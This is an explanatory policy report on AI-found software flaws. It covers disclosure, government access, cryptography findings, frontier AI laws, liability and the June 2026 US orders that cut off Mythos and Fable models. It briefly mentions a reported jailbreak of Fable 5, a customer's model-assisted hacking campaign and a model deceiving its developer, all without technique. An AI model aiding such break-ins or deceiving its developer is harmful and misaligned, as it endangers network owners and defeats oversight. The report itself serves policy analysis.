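A provider that finds flaws faster than others can fix them builds up a stock of unfixed flaws that spy agencies would want. At the start of November, Anthropic had details of about 4,500 reported flaws that, as far as it knew, might still be unfixed. Outside firms had confirmed up to 4,100 more, including some duplicates, that had not been sent to maintainers through the outside-review process. More than 28,000 other possible flaws had neither gone through outside review nor been sent directly to maintainers.

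Anthropic says little publicly about who can open its files on the flaws its model finds. Its researchers and the six outside firms need at least some of them. The case of Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, shows why background checks are not enough. A provider should give each reviewer access only to the flaws that person is working on, log every file opened, and store working exploits separately from written descriptions. It should also protect the model's records of its searches in the same way, since they contain the same secrets.

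Anthropic publishes a ledger that lets outsiders check its claims later without revealing the flaws now. For each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger lists a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Its dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so anyone who wants independent proof of timing has to save copies of the page.

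Glasswing partners also know about flaws the model has found. According to Quartz (2026), they originally had to keep this information inside the programme, so a partner might know about a weakness in a supplier's product and be unable to warn others who relied on it. Anthropic changed the rule in May. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now tell other companies' security teams, open-source maintainers, government agencies, journalists and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure standards, but they decide whom to tell, so more people will learn of some flaws before a fix exists.

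### Telling a government before there is a fix

A government that learns of a flaw can warn hospitals and power companies, and it runs a lot of vulnerable software itself. It may also want to exploit the flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so the same report could be useful for both.

The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review. Other agencies, including the CIA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, say whether they want to disclose it or keep it secret. They weigh the flaw's value for spying or police work against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users could protect themselves. If they can't agree,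 a board drawn from the agencies votes. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws kept secret.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret. The NSA runs the secretariat for the process. Agreements with outside parties can also restrict what agencies disclose, so a broker that sells the government an exploit may be able to keep the flaw from being fixed.

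Unlike a government, an AI provider has no intelligence mission to weigh against repair, so it has much less justification for keeping a flaw secret. It should normally tell the software's maker before the government, or at the same time. If officials need to act before a fix exists, the provider can often give them the product's name and a way to reduce the risk while withholding the exploit. It could also give early notice on the condition that the government neither uses the flaw nor delays its disclosure. The provider would struggle to check compliance, but agencies that favour repair could at least cite the written condition.

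Anthropic's disclosure policy has no rule on early notice to governments. It needs one because the US government also uses the company's models. By May, the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and fix flaws in federal systems.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a group President Trump had ordered created in June, to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes an arrangement in which leading AI developers and operators of essential services share information about flaws and avoid duplicating work. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source models were taking part but didn't name them.

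Several companies may now be scanning the same popular library and preparing to report the same bug to its maintainer. A clearinghouse could match those findings and send one report. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes a voluntary clearinghouse whose purposes include reducing duplicate scanning and coordinating repairs.

However, Gold Eagle may have to collect findings to match them, which would put many companies' unfixed flaws in one place. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), and the presidential order gave the NSA's director a consulting role. A provider should therefore ask who can read a submission, and whether it could enter the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, before sending details of an unfixed flaw. Matching hashes instead of full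 reports might help in simple cases, but two companies will rarely describe the same bug in identical words.

Gold Eagle's early record gives little reason to expect a quick solution. A month after the announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the group could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. By 3 September, Wiley had listed it among several new federal, state and private options for sharing flaws. If each scheme sends its own reports, maintainers could receive more duplicates than before. The most useful evidence of progress would be counts of duplicate reports prevented and fixes that maintainers released sooner as a result.

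### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to write a fix within weeks or months. Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, can be much harder to fix. If the mathematics of a cryptographic method is weak, every product that uses the method has the same flaw. No single maker can remove it, and replacing the method across the internet takes years.

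On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

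Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

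The statement did not mention a pause in research, but news reports did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

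The same sources said the NSA was considering further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

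Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, disagreed with slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived years of attempts to break it. It adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, even though they had reportedly already paused.

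Her case is very strong for research on systems meant to replace the old ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic could publish the attack because it affected no system in production. If a pause had prevented that work, engineers might have begun to rely on HAWK before anyone noticed the problem.

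Goldwasser's case is weaker when applied to turning a known weakness in an old system into a working attack. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Defenders already have good reason to switch away from the old system. A finished attack would add little to that reason, and it would give thieves something far more valuable to steal. Few organisations have comparable models and computers, so a pause at three labs might give defenders some more time to switch. How much time depends on how close foreign labs are to being able to build such an attack, which is not clear from the public evidence.

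A sensible restriction would therefore cover attempts to complete attacks on systems still in wide use, but leave researchers free to test the replacements. It would also need an end date, because its purpose is to give people time to switch.

The NSA's proposed first look raises the same conflict of interest as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the stakes are higher because a weakness in common encryption would be very useful to a code-breaking agency. The government warned the public, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies expected. But he also says the labs and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The warning was useful even without the method, since Google and Mozilla responded by speeding up their moves to stronger encryption.

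## What the law requires and where governments control access

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have voluntarily told the US government about their cryptography findings. Frontier AI laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report very serious harm. None expressly requires a provider to verify its security customers, ban attackers or warn victims.

### What the four main laws require

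California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but put most of their duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
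|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; safety plan and audits on 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Assess and reduce the most serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
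| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 was the first American law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and is milder than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The legal text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's safety plan to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The company must follow its plan, so any promise in it to watch for catastrophic cyberattacks is a legal duty. The company can drop the promise if it publishes the change and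 its reasons within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) partly solves this problem. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company, let the auditor see unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks the company against its own plan and the law's disclosure rules, so the audit will include little about hacking if the plan does.

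The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups it with the duties that begin in 2028, but the Act's reporting section has no such date. A cautious provider would be ready by January 2027, when New York's law takes effect anyway, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In Europe, the AI Act is binding but its code of practice is voluntary. Georgetown University's CSET lists four duties under the Act: to test models for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Regulators presume that a company following the code meets these duties, while other companies have to show compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able since August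 2026 to demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled.

### When a provider must report a customer's break-in

The three state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". A customer's cyberattack normally qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Scale.** A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property includes intangible things, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.
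- **Autonomy.** The model carries out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- **Contribution.** The model materially contributes to the harm.

Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report GTG-1002's campaign even if SB 53 had been in force in September 2025. The campaign would not have met the law's autonomy requirement, because its operators chose the targets and approved the break-ins. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the damage came near the required scale either.

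The laws' autonomy condition doesn't specify whose supervision counts. Read literally, this means an attack isn't reportable if a criminal closely supervises it, however much damage it does. A regulator could argue that legislators meant lawful supervision, but the wording gives that argument little support. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets a much lower threshold for reporting. A company reports a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved, even indirectly. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

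The last three cases below are invented, and the answers for Europe assume that the company has signed the code and that the attack falls within EU law:

| A customer's attack | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a handful of break-ins, with people approving important steps | No report | Probably a report within five days |
| A criminal supervises a ransomware attack that destroys $2 billion of property | Probably no report | Report within five days |
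| A model conducts the same attack without supervision | Report within 15 days in California, and 72 hours in the other two states | Report within five days |
| A supervised attack permanently disables a power station's controls, costing $50 million and hurting nobody | No report | Report within two days |

Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for ten days, so its first report under the code would probably have been due before the investigation ended. The code allows for this by making updates due at least every four weeks and a final report due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

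Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The AI Act's definition prevails over the code's. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks as such. A company could argue that a break-in that caused none of these harms isn't a serious incident, although stealing people's personal data might breach fundamental-rights law.

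The state laws also do little to produce early warnings. All three require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But almost every kind of critical safety incident requires harm to have happened already. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

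Legislators had reason to set a high threshold, since a state office could not usefully read a report on every account a provider bans. But a law could set the threshold well below a billion-dollar disaster by requiring a report whenever a provider confirms that a customer has used its model to break into somebody else's network. It should also require the provider to tell the victim, because reports under all four laws go to authorities.

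### Liability for what customers do

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission. A provider deceived by its customer doesn't intend the break-in, so prosecutors would probably need evidence that its staff knowingly helped. The Act also lets victims sue, but not over negligently designed software. WhatsApp won such a suit against NSO Group, but NSO had built its system for break-ins.

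A victim could instead sue for negligence, but would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that this caused their loss. American courts are usually reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, and often reject claims for purely financial losses, which are the main result of many break-ins. The victim's best argument would be that the provider ran the model throughout the attack and could have stopped it. The provider's misuse reports could help show that it had foreseen such attacks.

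Knowing about misuse in general probably doesn't create a duty to act. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the terrorist group used their services and doing too little about it. That case concerned an anti-terrorism law, and an AI provider may know much more than those companies did. If Anthropic had identified one of GTG-1002's accounts and left it open, a company later attacked through that account would have a stronger claim than one attacked before Anthropic identified it.

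No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider is liable for a customer's cyberattack. The closest claims concern harm to users themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, but did not decide who was at fault.

The state AI laws give victims little help. The New York and Illinois laws don't give private people a right to sue over violations, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as the governor's attempt to soften the law's effect on liability. But all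 three laws leave a company's other legal duties in place, so they don't block a negligence claim.

A new European directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, property damage and some lost data. Most companies that suffer a break-in would gain nothing from it, and an individual would still have to show that a criminal's ability to misuse a model made it defective.

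### How liability would change a provider's behaviour

Supporters of liability argue that a provider will spend too little on safeguards if other people bear the losses from attacks. Victims have no say in how the provider checks its customers, but the provider can monitor accounts, improve its filters and buy insurance, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to do so.

The argument against making a provider liable for the harm its customers do is that it would pay for the harm but receive only a small part of the good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider earns $100 a year from an independent researcher whose work is worth $5,000 to other people. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the researcher is really an attacker who will do $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1,000. Giving access would have a net benefit of about $4,100, but a provider that had to pay for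 all the damage would expect to lose $900 and would refuse.

With no liability, the provider makes the opposite mistake. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the expected damage would be $10,000, well above the total benefit, yet the provider would still earn its $100 by giving access.

A negligence rule can avoid both problems if companies know what care it requires. In the first case, suppose reasonable checks cost $20 per customer and a provider that carries them out does not owe damages. The provider makes $80 and admits the researcher. But if nobody knows what a court will consider reasonable, a cautious provider may act as if it were liable for everything. Independent researchers would probably lose access first, because they bring in little money.

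If providers were liable only for misuse they knew about, they would have an incentive to keep no records, so a good rule would also cover misuse they could have discovered through reasonable monitoring. It would protect a provider that verified its customers, investigated warnings and acted promptly on confirmed misuse, even if some attackers got through. Legislators could write such a rule before the first large lawsuit, rather than leave a court to devise one in response to a single disaster.

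### The executive order and the June withdrawals

The US government has affected access to AI models more by intervening directly than by passing laws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for the models most capable of hacking. The NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide which models qualify.

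Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials can help the company choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

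An administration official explained the government's decision in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic described the problem as a narrow potential jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market.

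A government might reasonably want to pause a model while its maker fixes a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic did add a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. But the order matched the problem poorly, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The order also covered Mythos 5, a model that vetted defenders already used without Fable's filters, so the jailbreak alone doesn't explain why they lost access.

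The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models were available again by 1 July. By then, the government had also intervened in an OpenAI release. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", but considered it the best way to reach wider release.

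The government also helps choose individual customers by reviewing applications for the Specialized Access tier with Anthropic. This is sensible, since officials may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't. But Anthropic should say whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise, and give rejected applicants a way to challenge a mistake that came from government information.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

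The administration says that companies cooperate voluntarily and that the June order was exceptional. According to the think tank CEPA, the White House called the restrictions on Anthropic "a last resort". CEPA argues that the restrictions turned voluntary review into required oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and describes an involuntary system of approval before release, citing the treatment of both Fable and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The last two think tanks come from different political traditions, so partisan hostility doesn't easily explain their agreement.

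The administration is right about the text of its order. Just Security points out in a separate article that a president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. But export-control law is an existing authority, and Rozenshtein considers its use against Anthropic legally plausible, although he found the facts unclear. The government can therefore stop a model from reaching any foreigner even without requiring a licence for release. A provider that can't tell which users are foreign would then have to withhold the model from everyone.

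The critics are right that what happened in June would have made it hard for a company to treat the next request as optional. Anthropic refused a request to pause and then lost two products for 18 days under an order. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI accepted a restriction that it publicly disagreed with.

The evidence is weaker for the months since. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models. The government may have relaxed its control, or the companies may have got its agreement first. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

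An openly adopted licensing law would normally have published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the June directive failed to follow the rule of law, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The best defence of the administration is that a dangerous model may need to come offline within hours, while Congress can take years. That would justify an emergency power with published conditions, a short expiry date and a quick hearing for the provider, but not keeping the ordinary rules secret.

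### Defenders outside the United States

The June order applied equally to a German hospital's security team and a foreign spy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's account of the recall, partly because it cut off close allies. Many of them were already using Mythos to find weaknesses. Americans also lost access, but only because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. A provider better able to check nationality might have kept serving Americans and left foreign defenders without the model for the full 18 days.

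More providers may now develop the ability to establish users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive overall, but they would also make it easier for a government to cut off only foreigners. They would burden any security team with staff from several countries, including teams in the United States.

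Foreign governments and companies have reason to look for alternatives to U.S. models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and RANE warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undermines safety and governance worldwide. Defenders who switch to a less capable model for more reliable access may find fewer flaws. Attackers who use open models or stolen accounts don't depend on U.S. government permission, so they lose much less when Washington restricts a model.

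A security team outside the United States should therefore keep a second model ready, preferably one it can run on its own machines, and store its findings and tools where it can still reach them if its account is suspended. Providers can help by letting customers export their work after a government order and by asking officials for time to finish urgent repairs. The US government could exempt vetted defenders in allied countries from future orders unless it has evidence against a particular one. Many of these defenders protect software and networks that Americans also use.
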